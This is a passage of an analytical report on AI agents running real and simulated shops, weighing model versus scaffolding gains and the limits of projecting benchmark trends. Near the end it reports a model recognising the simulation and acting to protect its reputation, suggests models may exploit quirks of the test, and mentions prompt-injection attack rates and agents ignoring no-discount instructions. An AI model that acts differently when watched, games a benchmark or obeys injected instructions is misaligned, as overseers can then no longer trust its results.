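Andon Labs does not run either place mainly for profit. It told Ynetnews that its oversight lets the agent show what it can do, without steering decisions as they happen. It describes the café as a controlled environment for finding failures. An owner trying to make money would have corrected the staffing and ordering sooner, and might have closed the shop by now.

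## How much came from models, scaffolding and human help

In most of the experiments, several things changed between results, so it is unclear what caused earnings to rise or fall. Anthropic changed almost everything about its office shop between the two phases, and AI Digest's second fundraiser had better models but less help and a smaller audience. The simulations come closest to testing the model alone. Other researchers have run the same models with different scaffolding, and their results give a rough idea of how much the model and the scaffolding can each matter.

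### An example in invented numbers

Suppose a shop trades for a month in each of four set-ups, with the same customers every time. All the profits below are invented.

| | Old scaffolding | New scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $100 | $160 |
| New model | $200 | $400 |

Upgrading both the model and the scaffolding raises the profit by $300. If the owner upgrades the model first, it adds $100 and the scaffolding then adds $200. If the owner upgrades the scaffolding first, it adds $60 and the model then adds $240. The share of the gain attributed to the model is therefore a third or four fifths, depending only on the order of the upgrades.

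The two upgrades reinforce each other here. The new model alone would add $100 and the new scaffolding alone would add $60, so the other $140 appears only when the shop has both. This could happen if the new scaffolding includes a web browser that the old model can't use properly, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro lost days to its own misclicks while selling T-shirts. Averaging each upgrade's contribution over the two orders in which they could be added gives the model $170 and the scaffolding $130. This average, which economists call the Shapley value, is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't predict what either upgrade would do alone.

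Two upgrades can also fix the same problem. Suppose the shop's main problem was selling below cost, and either a smarter model or a list of purchase prices was enough to fix it, so either upgrade alone would have raised the profit to $350. Each could then be credited with $250 of the $300 increase.

An owner who upgraded everything at once would see only the $100 and the $400, which fit both versions of the example and also one in which the new scaffolding did nothing. Anthropic is in roughly this position, but with more factors. Two levels of human help would double the number of set-ups to eight, and two kinds of customer would double it again to sixteen. Anthropic has published results for only a few of them.

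### What each experiment can show

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 3 Pro | Model | Scaffolding, rules, no human help | $2,218 to $4,388 | Better models earned more, largely by avoiding collapses |
| Vending-Bench 2, Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon | Model | Scaffolding, rules, no human help | $5,478 to $16,484 | Better models tripled the record |
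| GPT-4o mini with a longer history | Scaffolding | Model, rules | Worse results | More memory does not always help |
| Opus 4.8 at Max and High effort | Reasoning effort | Model, scaffolding, rules | Much higher earnings at High | One setting can hide what a model can do |
| Anthropic's shop, spring to late 2025 | Model, tools, instructions, manager, sites, staff's habits | Owner, type of shop | Losses, then mostly profitable weeks | The whole package helped |
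| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the first fundraiser | Model | Tools, goal, audience | Only 3.7 Sonnet set up a donation page | The model mattered, on one attempt each |
| Fundraisers of 2025 and 2026 | Models, chat, outreach rules, charity, novelty | Task, number of agents, approximate hours | $1,984 to $510 | Other changes outweighed better models |
| Andon Café, Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5 | Model, publicity | Premises | Losses, then a modest improvement | Very little |
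| Andon Market, Sonnet 4.6 to later Claude models | Model, season, publicity | Lease, most of the stock | Continued losses | Newer models did not make up for the rent |

Apart from luck, the models account for nearly all of the rise in the simulations' record scores. But a newer model is not always better at business. Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7. In a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for software developers, Petersson said Anthropic had described removing a part of Opus 4.8's training meant to develop business skills, and he thought this was why it earned less. Nobody has tested this by restoring that training.

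The office shop's first change of model probably did little to stop its losses, and the tools and procedures probably did more, though the evidence from simulations is indirect. The new model, Sonnet 4, averaged only $968 in the first Vending-Bench, less than half as much as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another Sonnet 4 agent was behind the "Happy Hour". Sonnet 4.5 may have helped more later, but Anthropic's chart does not mark when the shop switched to it.

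Tekofsky believes the 2026 models were at least as good at raising money as the earlier ones. If so, the other changes together cost the campaign at least $1,474, the amount by which its fundraising total fell. They may have cost it more, with better models making up some of the loss.

Petersson's talk also included newer figures for the café in Stockholm. Under Gemini 3.1 Pro, it spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000, so it lost about $6,000 before fixed costs. GPT-5.5 then took over, and the results improved slightly. Petersson warned against reading much into this, because Gemini had managed the café during the burst of press coverage at the café's launch. Gemini had also ordered too much, so GPT-5.5 may have inherited stock it didn't have to buy.

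Andon Labs has begun to get around this problem by copying its real businesses into simulations. It keeps the agent's whole history up to a chosen moment, copies its environment and lets different models continue from there. It tried this after Gemini, hosting one of the company's AI radio stations, played a listener's request for a marching song of the Nazi-era German army. In 25 replays for each model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. Because only the model changed, this is strong evidence that the differences came from the models. But the test covers a single decision, and replaying months of trading would require simulated customers who behaved like the real ones.

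### Online shops with two kinds of scaffolding

The closest outside test, *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), had eight models run a simulated online shop for a simulated year, three times under each of two sets of scaffolding. One, ReAct, is a simple loop that gives the model the shop's 26 tools. The other, Hermes, adds software for running code, planning, keeping notes and storing reusable skills. The table gives average final assets for four of the models, in thousands of yuan.

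| Model | ReAct | Hermes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 | +12% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 | +188% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 | −4% |

Hermes raised assets by an average of 53 per cent across all eight models. Qwen3.7-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came sixth with ReAct and first with Hermes. A shop owner who replaced Kimi K2.6 with Qwen3.7-Max would have lost money with ReAct but more than doubled the result with Hermes.

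The choice of model accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation among the 16 averages, the scaffolding for 21 per cent, and particular pairings of the two for 17 per cent. The last share includes luck, which was considerable. Qwen3.7-Max's three runs with Hermes varied by 55 per cent of their average, and without that model the average gain from Hermes falls to 36 per cent. Three people with no e-commerce experience averaged 217,600 yuan, more than three and a half times the average of the best combination of model and scaffolding.

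*AutoVend* isolates the effect of the model by giving five models the same scaffolding. Each ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan, and the other four with between 92,000 and 148,000. A conventional program that followed fixed stock-control rules, with no language model, finished with 211,000 yuan, more than every model except GPT-6.1 Sol.

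Raising a model's reasoning effort can matter as much as switching to a new model. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), agents bid against other merchants in simulated auctions. GPT-5.4 made $266 at its default setting and $1,936 at high effort, while the best result of any model was $2,976. But in Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.8 earned less at its highest setting, so testing a model only at maximum effort may not show its best performance.

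Other business simulations are less useful for separating these factors. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) compares 18 models running an online shop for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with about 14 times its starting money. The benchmark tests how much models differ, but not how much the scaffolding contributed to their results. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried up to three kinds of scaffolding with seven models in a simulated supermarket. They published only each model's best run, so a difference between two models could come from the model, the scaffolding or luck.

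### One model with two scores

ARC Prize is a foundation that tests AI systems on puzzles that people find easy. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, compares the same model's results with two harnesses (a common name for scaffolding) on puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one called the Provider Adapter.

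With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so Astra had to work out much of the game again. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and compacts the history when it grows too long, so Astra could build on its earlier thinking. The adapter runs were cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best score compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

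With the adapter, reasoning effort also made little difference to Astra's scores. They ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent across the effort settings, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher using the adapter than it did at full effort using the standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar test of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent after OpenAI retained its reasoning and switched on compaction. The standard harness had been dropping the oldest messages, as the first Vending-Bench did. OpenAI sells the software with those settings, so it had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

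These results almost fill in a real version of the invented example.

| | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Missing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The missing score is Sol's on the games Astra played, which are not the public games OpenAI used. If Sol's score had risen in the same proportion there as on the public games, it would have been about 22 per cent. The new model would then account for 60 to 84 per cent of the total rise, depending on the order of the changes. This estimate is rough, and the test's maximum of 100 per cent also limits how much the adapter could add to Astra's score.

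Many headlines compared Sol's 7.8 per cent directly with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which credits the model with the whole improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage did this. The same two figures appear in one column of ARC Prize's *Results*, a table arranged by model and date, so a trend line fitted to that column would measure models and scaffolding together.

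### Why other studies disagree about scaffolding

Studies of coding and other tasks disagree on the effect of scaffolding, with findings ranging from almost no difference to a halving of a model's score. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compares results across many benchmarks, found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. In *MedicalHarness* (2026), the choice of model explained 58 per cent of the variation in scores on medical tasks. The harness explained 12 per cent, pairings of the two another 12 per cent, and chance 18 per cent.

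Scaffolding has a much larger effect when it suits the task badly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent with a scaffold designed for coding and 34 per cent with a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 per cent. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points with either scaffold. Scaffolding can therefore change every score without changing the gap between models, and a test of progress between models needs only that gap.

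Changing the scaffold can change how models compare. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agreed across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the low figure had a wide range of uncertainty. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the scaffold could reverse the order of two models. Both results suggest testing each model with several scaffolds, which Andon Labs has not done in a published vending test.

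The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement. On the memory tasks in *MedicalHarness*, the scaffold mattered more than the model among the three main models tested, but it mattered much less on the tool tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models solved coding problems at similar rates with three scaffolds, though Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved problem with one of them as with another. A coding problem ends within hours, while running a shop requires remembering suppliers, prices and promises for months, so the memory results are probably a better guide to shops.

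Better models may depend less on scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 34 to 54 per cent of the problems in a coding test, depending on the scaffold, while the range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was 73 to 78 per cent. But *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models with each of seven scaffolds, found that stronger models were less sensitive to the choice of scaffold on one measure of success, though not on another. Astra's 37-point gap on ARC Prize's games shows that even a very strong model can depend heavily on its scaffolding.

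### The case that models did most of the work

Andon Labs' simulations provide the best evidence for this view. The record score in Vending-Bench 2 tripled in a year with the same scaffolding and no human help. Only one published change of scaffolding has produced a gain that large in a business test, and that result, for Qwen3.7-Max, was based on three very uneven runs. The results of the two versions of Claude in the first fundraiser also support this view.

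How much scaffolding helps also depends on how well the model uses it. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper a browser and customer records, which would have been of little use to an agent that misread pages or never looked at its notes. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never reread its daily summaries. On this view, much of the improvement that Anthropic credited to its new tools came from models that were finally able to use them.

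This argument is weaker for Claude models after spring 2026, when several newer ones earned less than Opus 4.7. It is also weaker for the real businesses, since Andon Market's finances did not visibly improve when it changed models.

### The case for scaffolding

Ordinary software could have prevented the most expensive mistakes in the real shops. Anthropic's required price check largely stopped Claudius from quoting too low, and Printful's website blocked Gemini from selling shirts at a loss, whatever a customer said. A better model makes such mistakes less often, but software can rule them out, which matters more in a shop where one persuasive customer can set every price to zero.

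*AutoVend* supports the same point, because a program with fixed rules beat four recent models. Shi and colleagues also tested a simple rule-based program, with no AI, in their online shop. It beat four of the eight models when they used ReAct, but only two when they used Hermes. The additional tools in Hermes lifted three models above the program, while Kimi K2.6 fell just below it.

*Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a coding study that measured the parts of scaffolding separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the score, tools added 3.3, and software that intervenes between the model and its tools added 2.2, while a new set of general instructions alone lowered it by 2.3. This fits Andon Labs' finding that its agents commonly gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it. It fits less well with Anthropic's price check, which was also an instruction, but one that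 made the agent look something up, whereas a ban on discounts only required it to resist the customer.

Scaffolding probably helped Anthropic's shop more than it has helped in the simulations, because the shop started with obvious gaps, such as no reliable way to see what an item had cost. A shop without those gaps would gain less from more scaffolding, and the model would again become the main limit.

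### How to count human help

None of these comparisons includes human help, which the real projects describe but rarely measure. Four measures would cover most of it.

| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | How often people stepped in | A message can contain a hint or a complete answer | AI Village: about one to four steering messages a week |
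| Hours | What people's work would cost | Volunteers' and customers' time is easy to miss | Andon Market: two full-time workers, later three |
| Purchases approved or blocked | How often the agent's judgement needed correcting | People may approve orders without checking them | Anthropic: decisions by the AI manager, not by people |
| Losses reversed | How much money the rescues saved | Absurd promises inflate the total | Andon Labs: single cases, such as the Happy Hour |

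Anthropic and Andon Labs describe how their staff helped but don't give totals. Anthropic did count how often its AI manager approved or refused Claudius's requests, and a similar count could have shown how often people intervened. AI Digest comes closest to counting human help regularly, but its figure for steering messages leaves out approvals and advice from viewers.

Staff hours matter most for small shops. Suppose a vending machine sells $500 of goods in a month and makes $100 after paying its suppliers. Four hours of restocking at $20 an hour would leave $20. If an employee also stopped an order that would have lost $60, the machine would have ended the month $40 behind without that intervention. A report that listed the profit before labor, the labor cost and the prevented loss would let readers see whether the business was improving or the staff were working harder.

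Estimates of reversed losses would be more realistic if they counted each loss only up to the cash the agent could spend. The goods promised in the Happy Hour, for example, would have cost about 35 times the total sales of all seven of Andon Labs' machines up to then, and the shop could not have bought them.

The value of help also depends on the model that receives it. *AgencyBench* (2026) gives agents feedback from a simulated user after they fail a task, then lets them try again. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both passed 28.1 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt. With the second attempt, GPT-5.2 reached 53.1 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro only 37.5 per cent. Some of that gain would have come from a second try without feedback, so a better test would measure that too. Even so, two agents that perform equally well alone can differ widely with help, and a newer model in a real shop might earn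 more because it makes better use of the same advice.

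## Whether the trend supports extrapolation

The record score on Vending-Bench 2 tripled between November 2025 and November 2026. Epoch AI reports that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000 in a simulated year. Extrapolating from the six record scores gives dates from the end of 2027 to the 2030s for an agent to reach that amount, depending on the curve and the starting point, though one curve that fits the scores about equally well never reaches it.

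### What a projection needs

Extrapolating a trend requires enough results from the same test to show a pattern, and a reason to expect one shape of curve over another. Applying the projection to real businesses also requires evidence that agents with higher scores tend to trade better with real suppliers and customers.

Suppose a drinks shop takes in $100 a day in January and $200 a day in February. If sales rise by the same amount each month, the shop will take in $400 a day in April. If they double each month, it will take in $800. Two months of sales aren't enough to tell which forecast is right. If the shop moved to a busier street in February, neither forecast is reliable.

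The only reason to project models' scores at running a simulated vending machine along a line is that they have roughly followed one so far. Nothing fixes how fast the models improve, whereas Andon Market's rent can be projected because a lease fixes it at $7,500 a month for three years.

Vending-Bench 2 comes closest to meeting the requirements for extrapolation, since its published rules have stayed the same and nobody helps the agents. Results from the first version can't extend the series back to 2024, because the two versions ranked Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in opposite orders.

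### Projected dates for $63,000

The record rose from $5,478 on 18 November 2025 to $11,182 on 24 July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. That is an average of $23 a day, a rate at which the record would reach $63,000 in September 2032. If it instead kept doubling about every 241 days, as it did over this period, it would reach $63,000 in March 2028, more than four years earlier.

Two records since then have brought both dates forward. The latest is Gemini 4 Carbon's $16,484, reported by 新智元. Google at first gave the model only to a group of cyber defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), and the calculations below count from its announcement on 28 October. The score is 3.01 times Gemini 3 Pro's, which is 1.59 doublings in 344 days, or one every 216 days. Reaching $63,000 would take another 1.93 doublings, or 419 days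 at that rate.

| Records used | Gain per day | $63,000 at that gain | Doubling time | $63,000 at that doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Opus 5 | $23 | September 2032 | 241 days | March 2028 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | $19 | February 2034 | 352 days | December 2028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon | $32 | October 2030 | 216 days | December 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 to Gemini 4 Carbon | $32 | October 2030 | 255 days | March 2028 |

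In July, the doubling time measured from Opus 4.6 was 352 days instead of 241, which would have suggested that progress was slowing. Three months later, after two more records, the doubling time from the same starting point was 255 days. The choice of release date matters much less. *Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026) dates Carbon's general release to 10 November, and counting from then moves the last doubling date in the third row only to January 2028.

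Andon Labs fits a straight line to the scores of record-setting models, plotted by release date. In September 2026 the line rose by $822 a month and had an R² of 0.95, meaning it accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in those scores. If scores kept rising at that rate from GPT-6 Astra's $15,515, they would reach $63,000 in the middle of 2031. An earlier version of the line, recorded in *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, rose by $693 a month and had an R² of 0.97.

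Extending the earlier line from Opus 4.6's score gives a record of about $11,900 in late July and $14,050 in late October. Opus 5 scored about $700 below the line and Gemini 4 Carbon about $2,400 above it. The line gave the right direction and roughly the right size of gain, but only over a few months, while the dates in the table are one to seven years ahead.

### Three curves through the same scores

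Scores can grow in a straight line or by constant doubling, but they also often follow an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly in the middle and flattens near a limit. The table shows three curves that pass through both Gemini 3 Pro's score and Gemini 4 Carbon's. The $25,000 limit is invented.

| Curve | Largest miss on the four records in between | Record in late October 2027 | Reaches $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
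| S-shaped, levelling off at $25,000 | $2,080 | $23,400 | Never |
| Straight line | $2,230 | $28,200 | October 2030 |
| Constant doubling | $1,910 | $53,100 | December 2027 |

All three curves miss by about as much as the $2,094 range that Andon Labs publishes beside Opus 5's score, so the past records can't show which is right. Fitting curves to all six records, instead of joining the first and last, doesn't help either, because the best straight line and the best doubling curve each have an R² of 0.94. These fits use 23 April 2026 as the date for Opus 4.7, since Blockchain.News was reporting on its results by then. Even if the trend were certainly a straight line, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its slope would run from about $20 to $42 a day, so the record could reach $63,000 anywhere between 2029 and 2033. The next year's results should separate the three curves much better than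 the last year's have.

A player could earn more than $63,000. According to the summary that records the earlier line, Andon Labs regards that figure as a conservative estimate of what a good player could earn, at $206 a day. A full year at that rate comes to about $75,000, but the estimate seems to leave out the first 60 days, which the player spends studying sales. The other 305 days come to $62,830.

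According to the same summary, there is no theoretical maximum, since an agent could sell $500 tungsten cubes or talk its suppliers into giving goods away. The practical limit could be far lower, because one machine holds only so much stock and the sales formula cuts demand when prices rise. Much of the rise so far may have come from agents making fewer mistakes, such as overpaying for stock, letting the machine run low or paying fraudulent suppliers. An agent that already avoids these mistakes has little left to gain this way. Nobody outside Andon Labs can tell how close Gemini 4 Carbon is to that point without seeing its runs.

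### What fitting only the records does

Andon Labs' table had 63 models in September 2026, and the record series uses only a handful of them. A record can't fall, so a line through records slopes upwards even when most new models score below the record. For example, the five later Claude models that failed to beat Opus 4.7 have no effect on the line.

The series also switches between developers, from Google to Anthropic to OpenAI and back to Google. A business that stayed with one supplier would have seen a different rate of progress. Andon Labs' trend line through the best Grok models rises by $929 a month, while Anthropic's newest Opus model earned only about $160 a month more in September than in February.

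Luck also pushes records up as more models are tested. Suppose every new model had the same true average of $10,000, and chance typically moved a published average by $1,200 in either direction. The best of ten such models would score about $11,800 on average, and the best of forty about $12,600. The record would have risen by about $800 only because Andon Labs had tested more models.

This effect would be smaller if the published ranges describe the spread between single runs. Averaging five runs would then cut the typical error from $1,200 to about $540, and the best of forty models would score about $11,200. Luck probably also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score, the first in the series. Chance therefore can't explain a rise of $11,000, but it can easily change the slope.

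Across the published range of Opus 5's score, the projected date varies by 16 months. At the bottom of the range, $9,088, the doubling time since Gemini 3 Pro would have been 340 days instead of 241, and the projected date would have been February 2029. At the top, $13,276, the doubling time would have been 194 days and the date October 2027. With the lowest score, Opus 5 would not have set a record, and the last data point in a projection made in July would have been Opus 4.7. Running each record model twenty times instead of five would halve the error in its score, at four times the cost.

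The newest record may already be out of date. OpenAI released two more models in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and Andon Labs does not appear to have published a score for either.

### The projection that Chinese models would take the lead

A trend line fitted in early 2026 showed Chinese models gaining $1,398 a month on Vending-Bench 2, which would put them ahead of Western models around June. The line appears to come from an early version of a chart that Andon Labs publishes beside its leaderboard. The chart fits one line to the Chinese records and another to the Western records, and marks where they cross.

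The Chinese and Western trend lines did not cross in June. The Western record was then $10,937, set by Opus 4.7. The best Chinese score that Andon Labs had published by September was $8,314, from Zhipu's GLM-5.2, about 24 per cent below Opus 4.7's. By September GPT-6 Astra had raised the Western record to $15,515, widening the gap from about $2,600 to about $7,200. A gain of $1,398 a month would have added nearly $10,000 to the Chinese record in seven months, more than the best Chinese model's entire balance.

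The date when the Chinese and Western trend lines were projected to cross kept moving later. In the spring version, the Chinese line rose by $1,004 a month and the lines crossed in February 2027. In the September version, it rose by $1,047 a month, against $822 for the Western line, and the lines crossed in October 2027.

The September projection has the same weakness as the first. The Chinese line had an R² of 0.98, against 0.95 for the Western line, but it runs only through models that set a Chinese record. GLM-5.3 scored slightly less than GLM-5.2, so it was left out and did not lower the line. Andon Labs put the Chinese lag at 111 days, and the Western line rises by $27 a day, so the two fitted lines were about $3,000 apart in September. The actual records were more than twice as far apart. At $225 a month, the difference between the two slopes, closing the actual gap would take until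 about May 2029.

Crossing dates are also very sensitive to small errors in the slopes. A $3,000 gap that narrows by $225 a month closes in 13 months. If the Chinese slope were 10 per cent lower, the gap would take about 25 months to close, and if it were 10 per cent higher, about 9.

Broader measures suggest that Chinese models were catching up at the time but were still behind American ones. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the gap on leading benchmarks fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

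SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, has an explanation for why such gaps narrow without closing. It compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and many of the leading Chinese models are open. It says that a leading laboratory makes an advance, the others catch up on the benchmarks of that era, and then another advance opens the gap again. Extrapolating from a catch-up period will therefore always predict that the followers are about to take the lead.

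### Why the shops and fundraisers can't be projected

The results from real money have fewer comparable points, and they disagree about the direction.

| Series | Comparable results | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Two phases, with no published totals | Up |
| Andon Market | One shop's balance, at irregular dates | Continued losses |
| Andon Café | Two models in charge, in different conditions | Slightly up |
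| AI Village fundraisers | Two | Down |

The fundraisers show the problem with extrapolation most clearly. The total raised fell from $1,984 to $510 in a year. Extending that decline in a straight line gives minus $964 for the next campaign, in April 2027, while repeating the same proportional fall gives $131. Neither figure is informative about the agents, because so much besides the models changed. A third fundraiser under the 2026 rules would be more informative than any calculation from the first two.

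A trend in the weekly margins of Anthropic's office shop would mostly result from the company's changes to the shop. An upward trend would also have to level off, because a margin can't exceed 100 per cent.

Andon Market's rent and wages are mostly fixed, which allows a simple projection of when its money will run out. The shop used about $40,000 of its $100,000 between April and September, or roughly $7,500 a month. At that rate, the rest would last until about May 2027. If the $26,247 on the shop's screen in December was its balance, the money will run out around mid-February 2027. Andon Labs can add more at any time, and either date reflects the lease more than the agent's ability.

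### Reasons to expect further gains

Models have improved steadily on tests unrelated to vending machines. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before they answer. This rise is better evidence for extrapolation than six record scores on one test, because it covers two years and many tests.

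The developers are also working on abilities that a shopkeeping agent needs. Google says it trained Gemini 4 Carbon for complex tasks and high-pressure situations, and that the model has spent days on a single software problem. Help Net Security reports that in a test that hides malicious instructions in text the model reads, no attack succeeded against Carbon, while 0.7 per cent succeeded against its predecessor, Argon. Resistance to such attacks may also make an agent harder for a fraudulent supplier to cheat, though Andon Labs has not said that this is why Carbon did well.

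The simulation also leaves plenty of room for improvement, since the record is only about a quarter of the human estimate. In the separate AutoVend simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol earned more than twice as much as any of the other four models, so large jumps by new models are not limited to Andon Labs' test.

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Claude Fable 5.2 as a model for difficult, complex and long tasks. He cites its large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, as a sign that it can do previously impossible jobs. He also quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, calling the model "almost" AGI, or about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. One of the things Mollick asked it to do was start a profitable business.

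Together these are good reasons to expect the record on Vending-Bench 2 to rise again, probably within months. They don't show how fast it will rise, because none of them shows how index points convert to simulated dollars.

### Reasons to doubt the projections

Fable 5.2 led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 173.4 when Mowshowitz wrote, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon's 169.8, but it came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, where Carbon came first. The two kinds of score are only loosely connected, so general capability can keep improving without the newest leading model earning more from its vending machine.

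Mowshowitz thinks the high prices Fable 5.2 paid in the vending simulation are a sign that bargaining there works oddly, and that a large part of the test is spotting the oddities and exploiting them. If he is right, some of the rise in the record score comes from models getting better at this particular simulation, and that part would not carry over to bargaining with a real wholesaler.

What the test measures may also be changing, even though its rules are not. According to Andon Labs, Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and knew that the company publishes agents' misconduct. Several critics quoted by Mowshowitz say that the model was right to suspect a test, and that the instructions are wrong to claim that only the bank balance counts. A model that guards its reputation has a different goal from one that believes the instructions. As more models recognise the simulation, the scores will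 depend more on how each one reacts to being watched.

SemiAnalysis objects to long trend lines in general. It argues that developers improve on a benchmark until its scores no longer distinguish their models, and then everyone moves to a new one. It therefore recommends judging models and benchmarks one era at a time. Andon Labs replaced the first Vending-Bench after nine months. Vending-Bench 2 would have to last 25 months to show whether the record reaches $63,000 in December 2027, the earliest date in the table of projections.

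Some of the gains may also be expensive. paddo, a software developer who tests new models on his own code, quotes Google as saying that Carbon works by using more tokens than Argon. On his test, Carbon completed 17 of 20 runs cleanly, one more than Argon, but took about 30 minutes per fix. It used up his quota on a $99.99 plan in two hours, and Google was to double the price per token on 1 December. A small shop would have to weigh such fees against any extra profit from a new model.

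Any projection is weakest where it assumes that results in simulated trading will carry over to real trading. In February 2026, Futurism wrote that Opus 4.6 appeared to be a major improvement on the agents that had ruined the Wall Street Journal's vending machine, but Opus 4.6 had been tested in a simulation, while the earlier agents had dealt with hostile customers in a real newsroom. Nobody has published a comparison of several models' Vending-Bench 2 scores with the profits the same models made in one real shop.

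Evidence from other kinds of work suggests caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Anthropic has made a similar point about its office shop, saying that simulations have limits.
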